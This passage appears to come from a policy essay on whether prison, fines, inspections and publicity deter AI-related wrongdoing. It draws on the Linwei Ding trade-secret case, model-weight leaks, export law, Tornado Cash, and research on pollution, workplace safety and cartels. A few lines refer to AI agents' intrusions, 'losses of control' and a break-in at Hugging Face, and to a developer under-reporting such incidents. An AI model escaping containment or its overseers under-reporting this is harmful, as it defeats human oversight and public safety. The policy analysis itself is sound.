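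Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The probation office proposed six months at most. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity and his ruined career were enough to deter others. Chhabria disagreed. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as saying that a sentence without custody was "hard to swallow" for reasons including deterrence. He went above the standard range, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months. He also ordered Ding to pay about $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that some outlets report as $25,000 and others as $2,500.

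The sentence may change. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### How much a year in prison deters

Ding's sentence is typical for theft of commercial technology. Peter Kim, an engineer who stole networking-chip secrets from Broadcom, received eight months. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car programme, received 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He never served them because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology, received nearly four years.

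An engineer who looked up these cases would conclude that the usual sentence is about a year in prison, far below the ten-year maximum. But the chance of being caught probably matters more. If he thinks that chance is one in ten, raising the sentence from 12 months to the 70 that prosecutors wanted would raise his expected time in prison from 1.2 months to 7. Google could do the same without any change in the law by catching nearly 60% of thieves instead of 10%. If the first year in prison is the worst, as Shavell supposes, better detection would deter more than the longer sentence.

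Ding may well have thought about the consequences. While preparing to pitch his company, he joked to a colleague that he "won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time". Gong wrote in a 2019 email that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for its talent programmes while working for an American defence company. Both men went ahead anyway, but court files don't record how many engineers considered theft and decided against it, so a list of convicted thieves makes deterrence look weaker than it is.

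If the tip had reached Google two weeks later, Ding would have been in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. A thief who plans to emigrate has little to fear from an American prison if nobody notices the theft before he leaves. He couldn't safely return, but someone who wants to build a company in Beijing may accept that.

The US government has used sanctions to reach people abroad. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies under a law against trade-secret theft. One of them was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that the department says gave Zhisuan seed money. The sanctions may freeze the companies' American assets and restrict their banking, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denies investing and says nobody warned it. Sanctions need no trial,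 so the government can impose them on weaker evidence than a prosecutor would need. They could make investors with American business more careful about whom they fund, but they probably matter less to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers say is defunct.

None of this put legal pressure on Google. Prosecutors treated it as the victim, although Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, called its handling of the insider threat "horrific". Google has commercial reasons to protect its chip designs, but such reasons may be too weak for a model whose theft would mostly harm other people.

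### When the employer sues instead

A developer can also sue a departing employee. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. Within days a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. By comparison, the Ding prosecution took almost two years from indictment to verdict.

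Speed matters when the aim is to stop a secret from spreading, and a civil court can order someone to hand over his devices and delete his copies, as well as award damages. Shavell's argument for prison depends on the offender having few assets, which isn't always true of AI engineers. According to xAI, Li had recently sold about $7 million of its shares. Losing that much would deter many people. But damages for a stolen model could be far higher, and a court order does little against someone who has already left the country or posted the file online.

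### Leaks that nobody can reverse

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it offered to approved researchers. *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023) notes that the weights leaked one week later. Someone had posted a download link on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing the file, and within weeks hobbyists were running the model on laptops. No one is known to have been prosecuted.

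Arnold, a lawyer who was then at the Legal Priorities Project, warns that once a model's weights are out, the company cannot regain control of them or restrict malicious use. A copy works as well as the original, and whoever has it can run it offline, where nobody can monitor it. Recalling the model would mean finding and deleting every copy in every country.

Unauthorised access to a model is easier to contain than a leak of its weights. In 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can end the unauthorised access by closing the accounts involved, although it can't undo what the users have already done.

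Punishing a developer after model weights leak can't undo the leak, so its main use is to deter. An offence that applies only when a leak leads to serious harm would deter poorly. Suppose careless security gives weights a one-in-twenty chance of leaking, and leaked weights have a one-in-ten chance of enabling a serious attack. The offence would then apply to one careless developer in 200. If the law instead made inadequate security an offence and inspectors caught one careless developer in five, the chance of punishment would be 40 times higher. Prosecutors also wouldn't have to prove that the attacker used the leaked model and couldn't have carried out the attack with another.

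A legislature that adopted such an offence would face a problem that Arnold raises about civil liability. If the law penalises a developer whose weights are stolen but allows it to publish them, the developer can avoid the penalty by publishing them first. Arnold suggests making developers strictly liable for harm caused with either stolen or published weights, perhaps with exemptions for those that meet set conditions or for smaller open-source projects. At a minimum, leading developers would have to maintain adequate security. Meta's conduct shows how little a leak can differ from a release. In July 2023, four months after LLaMA's weights leaked, it published the weights of the model's successor for almost anyone to download.

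### Whether publishing weights could be a crime

Developers that publish their models' weights do so openly and under their own names. If publication were a crime, the chance of detection would be close to 100%, so even a modest penalty should deter an established American company. It is unclear whether the US Constitution would allow such a law.

The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts have extended it to some computer code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic and sued because he needed a government licence to publish it. A district court ruled in 1996 that the program was speech. A panel of the federal appeals court agreed in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate ideas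 to one another. It did not decide whether object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads, was also speech. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers who study the insides of models could argue that weights do communicate something to them. The panel's opinion is also not binding, because the court later withdrew it.

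Even if weights are speech, a ban on publishing them might survive a court challenge. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did, not what it expressed. A ban on publishing weights that can help build a biological weapon could be defended on the same grounds. A ban on publishing every large model would be harder to defend, because it would cover many harmless ones.

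Mark and Scher also examine laws that would require a licence before release. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for models if it has clear procedures. They are less confident about classifying AI research as secret, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government came close to that standard in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

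A legislature could avoid the prior-restraint problem by punishing publication afterwards. A 1999 federal law already makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the person intends them to be used for a violent crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use them for one. A developer that posts weights for everyone has no particular recipient in mind and usually hopes for good uses. A similar law for weights would therefore catch a terrorist sympathiser who released a model, but not an ordinary company. To reach the company, legislators would have to accept recklessness or a less culpable mental state, which would make a constitutional challenge more likely to succeed.

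### Export controls

Existing export law offers another route. A person who wilfully violates American export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving fault.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any published model was known to have used. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Other provisions remain, including limits on helping foreign weapons programmes, and prosecutors might use them against someone who knowingly sent a model to such a programme.

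The 2025 rule expressly exempted published weights, and export law generally does not cover technology anyone can freely obtain. An employee who secretly emailed controlled weights to a company in China could therefore have gone to prison, while a developer that posted the same weights on a public website, where that company could download them, would probably have broken no export rule. Arnold warned about this incentive. Closing the gap would mean treating publication as an export, as the government tried to do with encryption in the 1990s, and would revive the free-speech dispute that Bernstein started.

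### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The nearest test of criminally punishing developers for software that others misuse comes from cryptocurrency. Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' deposits to hide where the money came from. Some users wanted privacy, but North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds. In August 2023 federal prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Two years later a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

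The verdict offers limited help for prosecuting open release. Prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners ran a business, operated the website most customers used, made money from it, and carried on after learning that some customers were criminals. They did not argue that publishing code was itself a crime. An AI developer that sells access to its model and ignores warnings about a customer resembles Storm much more than one that posts weights and has no further involvement with them. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime.

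Tornado Cash also kept running after the prosecution. Its core programs are on the Ethereum network, and neither Storm nor the government can change or delete them.

But criminal cases of this kind did change how other developers behaved. In April 2024 prosecutors arrested the founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service. Within days zkSNACKs, the company behind a rival called Wasabi Wallet, blocked American users, and by June it had closed its mixing service. The French company ACINQ withdrew its Phoenix wallet from American app stores, citing uncertainty about the law, although Phoenix was a payment app and not a mixer. The app returned in April 2025, around the time the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing many such cases.

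A few companies are too small a sample to measure deterrence, and they may also have had business reasons for acting. But the timing suggests that established software companies respond quickly to a credible threat of prosecution, and that some with little to fear withdraw useful products too. AI developers that publish weights are mostly established companies, so a similar law would probably have both effects on them. It would do less to stop anonymous groups or foreign developers. After zkSNACKs closed its Wasabi server, other people used the public software to set up their own.

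### Evidence from leaks of classified information

Governments threatened leakers with prison long before AI companies had model weights to protect. Like an employee with legitimate access to secret documents, an employee with legitimate access to secret weights can copy a great deal in minutes and do irreversible damage. But government employees go through security vetting and know they could go to prison, while many AI engineers have probably never thought about section 1832, the federal law against stealing trade secrets.

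The chance of punishment for leaking classified information has been low. The FBI told Congress that intelligence agencies reported 183 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, about one for every 13 reports. Many leaks never reach the Justice Department, so the share of all leaks that led to a suspect was lower still.

The Obama administration charged more people with leaking to the press than all earlier administrations combined, and sources seem to have become more cautious. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed dozens of journalists for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), and many said officials had become less willing to talk, even about unclassified matters. The journalists had an interest in saying so, and they blamed electronic surveillance as well as prosecutions. Surveillance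 makes leakers easier to identify, so their account fits the view that people respond to the chance of being caught.

The largest leaks of government secrets continued despite the threat of long prison sentences. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began to appear in June 2013, in the same week that Chelsea Manning, who had given military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, went on trial facing a possible life sentence. Snowden had taken the threat seriously enough to fly to Hong Kong first. In 2024 a court sentenced Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman, to 15 years for posting secret documents in an online chat group, largely to impress his friends. Harsh sentences may have discouraged the many officials who might have passed on a single document, but they did not stop the few people who released thousands. Deterring most people would not be enough to protect model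 weights, because a single leak can release the whole model.

### Which motives a prison term can reach

Criminal penalties are most likely to deter people who steal for money or a better career. Ding compared jobs, negotiated a salary and hid what he was doing, which suggests he weighed gains against risks. The threat of prison can outweigh a salary if the thief expects someone to notice the theft before he leaves the country.

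Some people leak out of conviction. An engineer might publish weights because he thinks no company should control such a powerful model. The threat of prison may dissuade him if he is wavering, but someone who sees himself as acting for the public good may accept punishment or plan an escape, as Snowden did. Current law may not cover him. Section 1832 requires that he meant someone to benefit economically, and section 1831 that he meant or knew a foreign government would benefit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also of little use to prosecutors, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who misuses files he is entitled to open does not violate it. Prosecutors could try criminal copyright infringement, but no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. A law written for this case would remove the doubt, and would probably have to exempt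 employees who reveal genuine safety problems without releasing the model.

Foreign intelligence officers who direct a theft from abroad have almost nothing to fear from an American court, but the employees they recruit have reason to fear one, at least until they leave the country. The 15-year maximum for economic espionage is aimed at these employees. A recruit whose family lives under the foreign government may fear that government more. The Ding case also shows how hard it is to prove the link to a foreign government. If the acquittal stands, prosecutors will often have to settle for the trade-secret charge, which carries shorter sentences.

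Prison terms do least to deter carelessness, such as an engineer's mistake in setting up a server. Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to lose national defence information through gross negligence, but prosecutors have hardly ever used this law. A similar offence for model weights would have to cover the managers who decide how many people can copy the weights and how closely anyone monitors that access.

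## Corporate crime, pollution and workplace safety: the measured effects

Factories often pollute rivers and injure workers because someone saved time or money on a precaution, and a developer might leave a server exposed for the same reason. Governments have punished companies for such carelessness for decades, sometimes with criminal sanctions but much more often with civil penalties, so researchers have many cases to study. They have found good evidence that inspections and civil penalties can deter, but much less evidence on whether prosecution does.

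### The pooled evidence

The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, released the first such review of this research, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). Simpson and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of any legal measure against corporate crime. They found 265 that qualified but summarised only 106, because many did not report enough data. They defined corporate crime broadly, including price-fixing and fatal safety breaches but also minor civil violations such as failing to submit a report.

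The team converted each study's result into an effect size, which puts different results on a common scale. Some effect sizes were correlations between enforcement and compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is the strongest possible. Others were differences between two groups, such as firms covered by a law and firms outside it, measured in standard deviations. For both types, a positive number means that enforcement was associated with less offending. The team then averaged the results separately for each type of measure, and for companies and individuals. The table shows the averages from studies that used data from a single point in time, which were the most common kind.

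| Measure | Effect on companies | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference of 0.02 (5 studies), just short of significance | Too few studies |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation of 0.08 (10 studies) and difference of 0.20 (5 studies), neither significant | Correlation of 0.03 (11 studies) and difference of 0.03 (6 studies), neither significant |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation of −0.06 (18 studies), not significant; difference of 0.87 (8 studies), significant | Correlation of 0.10 (2 studies), significant |
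| Several measures combined | Correlation of 0.11 (6 studies), significant | Correlation of 0.10 (5 studies), significant |

Of the 25 averages in the whole review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them.

Punitive sanctions, which include prosecutions, guilty verdicts, jail terms and fines, are the category closest to the threat of prosecution. The correlation was 0.08, so differences in punishment accounted for less than 1% of the differences in companies' offending. The wide margin of error ran from a slight increase in offending to a modest deterrent effect. Two studies that followed companies over time averaged −0.05, which was also too close to zero to mean much.

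The results for regulatory policy (including inspections and agency budgets) conflict. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, while 18 that measured correlations found none. Simpson and colleagues conclude in their review that no company-level effect of regulatory policy was significant, although their results include a significant one. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department web page that rates crime-prevention practices, classes these measures as "Ineffective". For regulatory policy, it relies on the 18 correlational studies and leaves out the other eight, so the rating is harsher than the review justifies.

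Four members of the team published a second analysis two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), using 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers therefore recommend regular inspections with some education for the industry, backed by a mixture of other measures. The agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation, because the same researchers drew on much the same literature.

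The result for combined measures is also less impressive than it looks. In the 2014 review, this category covered studies in which researchers merged several things into one score, for example by adding managers' estimates of the risk of prosecution to their estimates of the risk of inspection. The result may mean that several measures together deter better than one, or just that a broad score better reflects how strictly the authorities enforce the law.

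*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter that draws heavily on this work, concludes that passing new corporate crime laws is ineffective by itself and that arrest and prison work inconsistently. It finds some evidence that civil and criminal fines work, but only in the short term and only when they are very high.

### What weak results can show

Punishment may work even when the average measured effect is weak, because regulators punish the worst companies most. Suppose a fine cuts a plant's violations from ten a year to six, while a cleaner plant that has never been fined commits three. A study that compares the two plants after the fine will find twice as many violations at the punished one, even though the fine worked.

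Other flaws make deterrence look stronger than it is. Simpson and colleagues found larger effects in older studies and in those that did not control for other explanations. In the few categories where they could compare designs, experiments found smaller effects than other studies. Studies based on self-reports tended to find more deterrence than those based on official records. People who tell a researcher they would obey the law may behave differently when their bonus depends on a launch that is running late.

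An average can also hide large differences between fields. If fines worked well against water pollution and not at all against bribery, pooling the two would suggest a small effect on both. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own corporate crime data to show that averaging studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*.

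The deterrent effect of punishment may vary as much between people as between fields. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996), in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, asked business students how likely they would be to commit corporate crimes described in short scenarios. The threat of punishment mattered for students with fewer scruples, but it made little difference to those who thought the act was seriously wrong, because they did not intend to do it anyway. An AI company probably employs both kinds of people, so a criminal law might change what a few managers do without affecting most of their colleagues.

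The pooled evidence counts against the claim that punishing companies reliably and greatly reduces offending. It does not show whether a particular offence would work, and it does not separate the effects of criminal sanctions from those of civil penalties, because the category of punitive sanctions includes both.

Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) accepts the conclusions of the second analysis but thinks researchers should pay more attention to harm. He argues that policymakers care about safety violations mainly because they want fewer deaths and injuries, and that a company could reduce its violations without making anyone safer. The better studies of pollution and workplace safety measure discharges and injuries directly.

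### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on ordinary crime, Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught is what deters people. This refines criminologists' long-held view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. People who are arrested can lose their jobs and their families' respect before any court sentences them, and these losses may exceed the official punishment.

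Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing. One was a randomised trial among people who had not paid court-ordered fines. Those who faced an imminent threat of jail were much more likely to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells", even though the jail term would have been short.

Long sentences had much less effect. In California, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors obtained much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with criminal records, but this had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Two other studies found that young people did not offend noticeably less when they reached the age at which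 adult courts could punish them. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional crimes, if any.

None of these offenders ran a company. An executive usually has more to lose from an arrest than someone with a criminal record, which strengthens the case for certainty. But his lawyers may also tell him how long he could spend in prison, which could make him more sensitive to severity. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, earlier research on regulation had estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, the economist Lana Friesen found that raising the severity of punishment deterred more than an equivalent increase in its probability.

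If Nagin's finding holds for AI developers, detecting their agents' intrusions more reliably would deter them more than lengthening a maximum sentence that courts have never imposed.

### Fines for American paper mills

Water pollution is among the best-measured fields because large plants must report their discharges. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of solids and organic waste. The mills had to report both every month, and regulators inspected each mill about once a year. In an average month, slightly more than 2% of the mills broke their limits, and nearly half broke them at least once over the nine years.

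When a regulator fined a mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds over the following year. At a 2% monthly rate, ten mills in a state would commit about 2.4 violations a year, and a fall of two-thirds would leave fewer than one.

Most of the effect came from other mills, which responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Few detected violations led to any sanction, so managers did not know how strict their regulator was, and they learned more when it fined a neighbouring mill. Earlier researchers had looked only at the punished plant's behaviour and so missed most of the deterrence.

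Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. One additional fine reduced violations much more than one additional inspection. Inspections are still needed, because regulators use them to check the monthly reports and gather evidence for fines.

The main threat to these results is that the mills reported their own violations. If a fine frightened managers into under-reporting, compliance would seem to improve even if pollution did not fall. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, when lying would be harder, and found no significant difference. The check is imperfect because regulators had to discuss inspections with the mill's managers beforehand, which gave the managers time to clean up. Fines may also follow unusually bad periods, after which violations would have fallen anyway. That could explain a fall in violations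 at the fined mill more easily than one at its neighbours.

These fines were civil penalties, so the study is evidence that a government can deter pollution without convicting anyone. But criminal law may have helped, because employees could be jailed for deliberately misreporting discharges. Shimshack and Ward think this gave employees a strong incentive to report honestly, though they did not measure its effect. If they are right, a government might do well to use civil penalties for an AI developer's security lapses and reserve prosecution for staff who lie about them.

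Other research on pollution suggests that the severity of penalties also matters. Shimshack and Ward describe a study by Sarah Stafford in which hazardous-waste violations fell after regulators raised the maximum penalty. Enforcement can also lead companies that already obey the law to pollute less. Because discharges vary unpredictably, some plants stay well below their limits to avoid exceeding them by accident. A developer that feared penalties might similarly build stronger containment than the law required.

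Strict enforcement can also drive activity elsewhere. Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian found that paper companies moved production away from states with strict regulation, and another study found that steel mills were more likely to close if they could expect heavy enforcement. A developer can move a test to a data centre in another country more easily than a paper company can move a mill, though it may still have to obey American law if its staff and customers are in the United States.

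### Prosecuting polluters

In *Environmental Crime and Punishment* (2010), Christian Almer and Timo Goeschl compared environmental offences recorded in different German states over several years. They found evidence that stricter criminal enforcement was associated with fewer offences.

The German evidence bears more directly on the threat of prosecution than the American research on fines, but it is harder to interpret. Police who look harder for pollution record more of it, so the number of recorded offences is a poor measure of actual pollution. And if the police in one state record many trivial offences that prosecutors later drop, that state will have both a high crime rate and a low conviction rate, even if convictions deter nobody. German criminal law also punishes individuals, not companies, and many of the cases involve minor offences such as dumping waste. The findings may therefore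 apply better to an individual engineer than to a large developer.

To compare criminal and civil penalties directly, researchers would need similar violations that led to prosecution in some places and civil penalties in others. Such cases are rare because prosecutors usually choose the worst violations. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, a plan for updating the Campbell review, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) acknowledge that researchers know relatively little about whether prosecution deters companies better than civil lawsuits or regulation.

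Michael Faure and Katarina Svatikova (2012), in *Criminal or Administrative Law to Protect the Environment?*, compared how often authorities in several western European countries and regions punish environmental violations. Where authorities relied mainly on criminal law, prosecutors dropped many cases. Faure and Svatikova argue that administrative fines, a form of civil penalty, let a government punish more violations at lower cost. They studied the certainty of punishment, not how companies respond to it. But if certainty matters as much as Nagin believes, a criminal offence that prosecutors seldom use may deter less than a smaller civil penalty that regulators impose routinely.

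### Safety inspections and publicity

The most convincing study of workplace safety is close to a true experiment, because California's safety agency chose some companies in hazardous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected companies with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

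Random selection largely removes the problem that inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces. The main doubt is why injuries fell. Companies may have been responding to penalties, which would be deterrence, but inspectors may also have pointed out hazards that the owners had never noticed. Every company had a single site, and many were small. A large AI developer with its own security team might learn less from an inspector, though an inspector could still notice that a supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet.

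Older research suggests that penalties matter. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff (2005) found that when inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) led to penalties, they reduced injuries by about 19% between 1979 and 1985 and by 11% between 1987 and 1991. Between 1992 and 1998 the reduction was about 1%, which could easily have been chance. The inspections were not random, so these estimates are less secure than the Californian ones. But the decline suggests that a policy can stop working even when the law stays much the same.

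Publicising a penalty can reduce violations at other workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with large fines, usually those above a cutoff of about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it, which probably had similar violations but were not publicised. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement.

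His method would mislead if inspectors moved certain companies above or below the cutoff, for example to spare a cooperative employer embarrassment. It also measures only the effect of publicity, mostly in local news, about fines of roughly $40,000. Reporters around the world covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face before any regulator had acted. A press release would add little to that coverage, although the stigma of a criminal conviction might add more.

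Under federal workplace safety law, it is a crime for an employer to kill a worker by wilfully violating a safety standard. The maximum prison term for a first offence is six months, and prosecutors have rarely brought charges. The measured improvements in American workplace safety are therefore mostly evidence about the effects of inspections, civil penalties and publicity.

### Manslaughter laws for companies

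Britain and Australia have gone further and created special offences for companies that kill people through bad management. The British law grew out of disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed 193 people. The manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the guilt of anyone senior enough to count as its directing mind.

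The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 came into force in April 2008. A company is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care. Failures by senior management must have been a substantial part of that breach, but prosecutors need not prove that any one manager committed a crime. The court can impose an unlimited fine and order the company to publicise its conviction. Individuals cannot be convicted under the Act, although prosecutors can charge them with ordinary manslaughter.

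The first conviction under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 came in 2011, when a court fined a small company, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, £385,000 after a pit collapsed and killed one of its geologists. The Act led to fewer than 30 convictions in its first ten years, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. The owner of a small firm often runs the site, so prosecutors can easily connect senior management to the death. The Act was supposed to make large companies easier to convict, but they have had little reason to expect prosecution.

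Deaths at work in Britain fell from about 230 in the year before the Act to about 150 two years later. The Act may not have caused this fall, because deaths had been falling for decades and a deep recession that began in 2008 reduced work on building sites, where many fatal accidents happened. The effect of a later increase in penalties was easier to separate from the economy. From February 2016, new sentencing guidelines tied fines for safety offences to a company's turnover, and fines rose sharply. Yet annual deaths stayed between roughly 135 and 150 for several years before and after the change. Higher fines may have prevented some deaths while other changes added to the total, but they did not cause an obvious fall.

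The Australian Capital Territory created an offence of industrial manslaughter in 2004 and Queensland followed in 2017. By the end of 2024 every Australian state and territory had such an offence. The laws typically cover individuals as well as companies, and Queensland's allows up to 20 years in prison. The first company convicted under the Queensland law, Brisbane Auto Recycling, was fined $3 million in 2020 after a reversing forklift killed a worker. Its two directors received suspended sentences for a separate offence of reckless conduct.

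Because the states acted at different times, researchers could in principle compare those with the new offence to those without it, but workplace deaths are too rare for the comparison to reliably detect a modest effect. In a state with 40 workplace deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about six. A law that prevented one death in ten would save four lives a year, and a standard statistical test would need nearly 40 years of figures from before the law and as many from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The lack of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence against these laws.

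Researchers could learn more from injuries and safety violations, which are much more common than deaths, but manslaughter laws punish only deaths. It would be even harder to measure the effect of an offence that applied only after an AI model had caused a catastrophe.

### What AI development lacks

Shimshack and Ward could measure deterrence because they studied 217 mills under 23 regulators, only some of which imposed fines. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and most of the American companies are based in California. If the state fined one of them and the others became more careful, researchers would have no comparable developers elsewhere from which to estimate what would have happened without the fine.

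The mills also had numerical limits, so anyone reading a monthly report could tell whether a mill had broken the law. No such number defines a properly sealed test environment or adequate protection for model weights. A legislature could set specific requirements, such as a limit on how many employees can copy the weights, but a developer might meet all of them and still be insecure.

Catastrophes are rare, but violations and smaller failures may be common enough to count. Voluntary disclosures are a poor basis for counting them, since OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to California's investigators. The reported number could fall after a new penalty because developers had become either more careful or more secretive.

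Regular inspection would help researchers tell the difference. Regulators visited the paper mills about once a year, and in the most thorough inspections they took their own water samples. No American agency routinely checks developers' logs and test environments in this way. If one did, it could compare incidents in the logs with those the developer reported, and choose some of its visits at random, as California's safety agency did.

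The effect on neighbouring mills may be the finding most likely to apply to AI. Managers changed their behaviour when they saw a regulator punish another mill, and AI developers watch one another at least as closely as paper companies do. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, before anyone had been punished. If one developer received a civil penalty or conviction, all the others would probably notice within a day.

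## Price-fixing cartels: prison combined with rewards for confessing

Companies that fix prices break the law on purpose, whereas paper mills rarely mean to exceed their discharge limits. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices, divide up customers or rig bids for contracts. The agreement is nearly always secret, and a few managers with authority over prices usually run it. These managers have time to weigh the extra profit against the punishment, as Becker's model assumes offenders do, so prison should deter price-fixing if it deters any kind of corporate crime.

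Governments disagree about how to punish cartels. According to the OECD background paper *Criminalisation of cartels and bid rigging conspiracies* (2020), 26 of 55 jurisdictions can impose criminal sanctions on individuals for cartels in general, and another ten can do so only for bid-rigging. The European Commission can fine companies heavily but cannot imprison anyone.

An AI developer that hides a leak or falsifies a safety test resembles a cartel, because it knows what it is doing and depends on the people involved staying silent. Cartels are poor evidence of whether penalties deter careless mistakes, such as misconfiguring a server. Harsh penalties are also riskier for AI development than for price-fixing, because they could discourage useful work, whereas cartels have no legitimate purpose.

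### Fines as a business cost

A company that expects to gain more from a cartel than it will pay in fines can treat the fines as a business cost. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), which argued for tougher penalties, estimated that the authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels. By Becker's reasoning, fines would then have to exceed four times the gain to deter.

Many companies could not pay fines that large. In *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), who were officials in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, calculate that deterring a typical cartel would take combined fines of about twice its annual sales. They assume that the members expect to raise prices by 10% for six years, which would bring in about 60% of one year's sales. The fines have to be much larger than that gain because they come years later and many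 cartels escape punishment. American companies' annual sales roughly equal their net worth, so a company that sold only the cartel's product might have to pay twice what it was worth.

Fining the managers themselves may not deter them, because the company can quietly repay them through a bonus or pay rise. One senior executive told a former head of the Antitrust Division that once prison was involved, "there is nothing that the company can do for me".

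Some companies do seem to keep fixing prices after being fined. The European Commission fined 510 cartel members between 1998 and 2014, and 89 of them were multiple offenders, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders*. But a company can belong to several cartels at once and be fined for them years apart, so some of the 89 may not have returned to price-fixing after a fine.

Ginsburg and Wright (2014), a federal judge and a member of the Federal Trade Commission, doubt that raising company fines further would help. They argue that well-run companies already take every precaution worth its cost, and that larger fines would only lead them to take wasteful ones. They agree with Hammond that jail is the greatest deterrent to cartels.

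### The race to confess

The United States can imprison people for price-fixing, but it lets the first cartel member to confess avoid punishment. It introduced this leniency programme in 1978, but only about one company a year applied, and none of the applications exposed a significant cartel. In 1993 the Antitrust Division made leniency much more certain.

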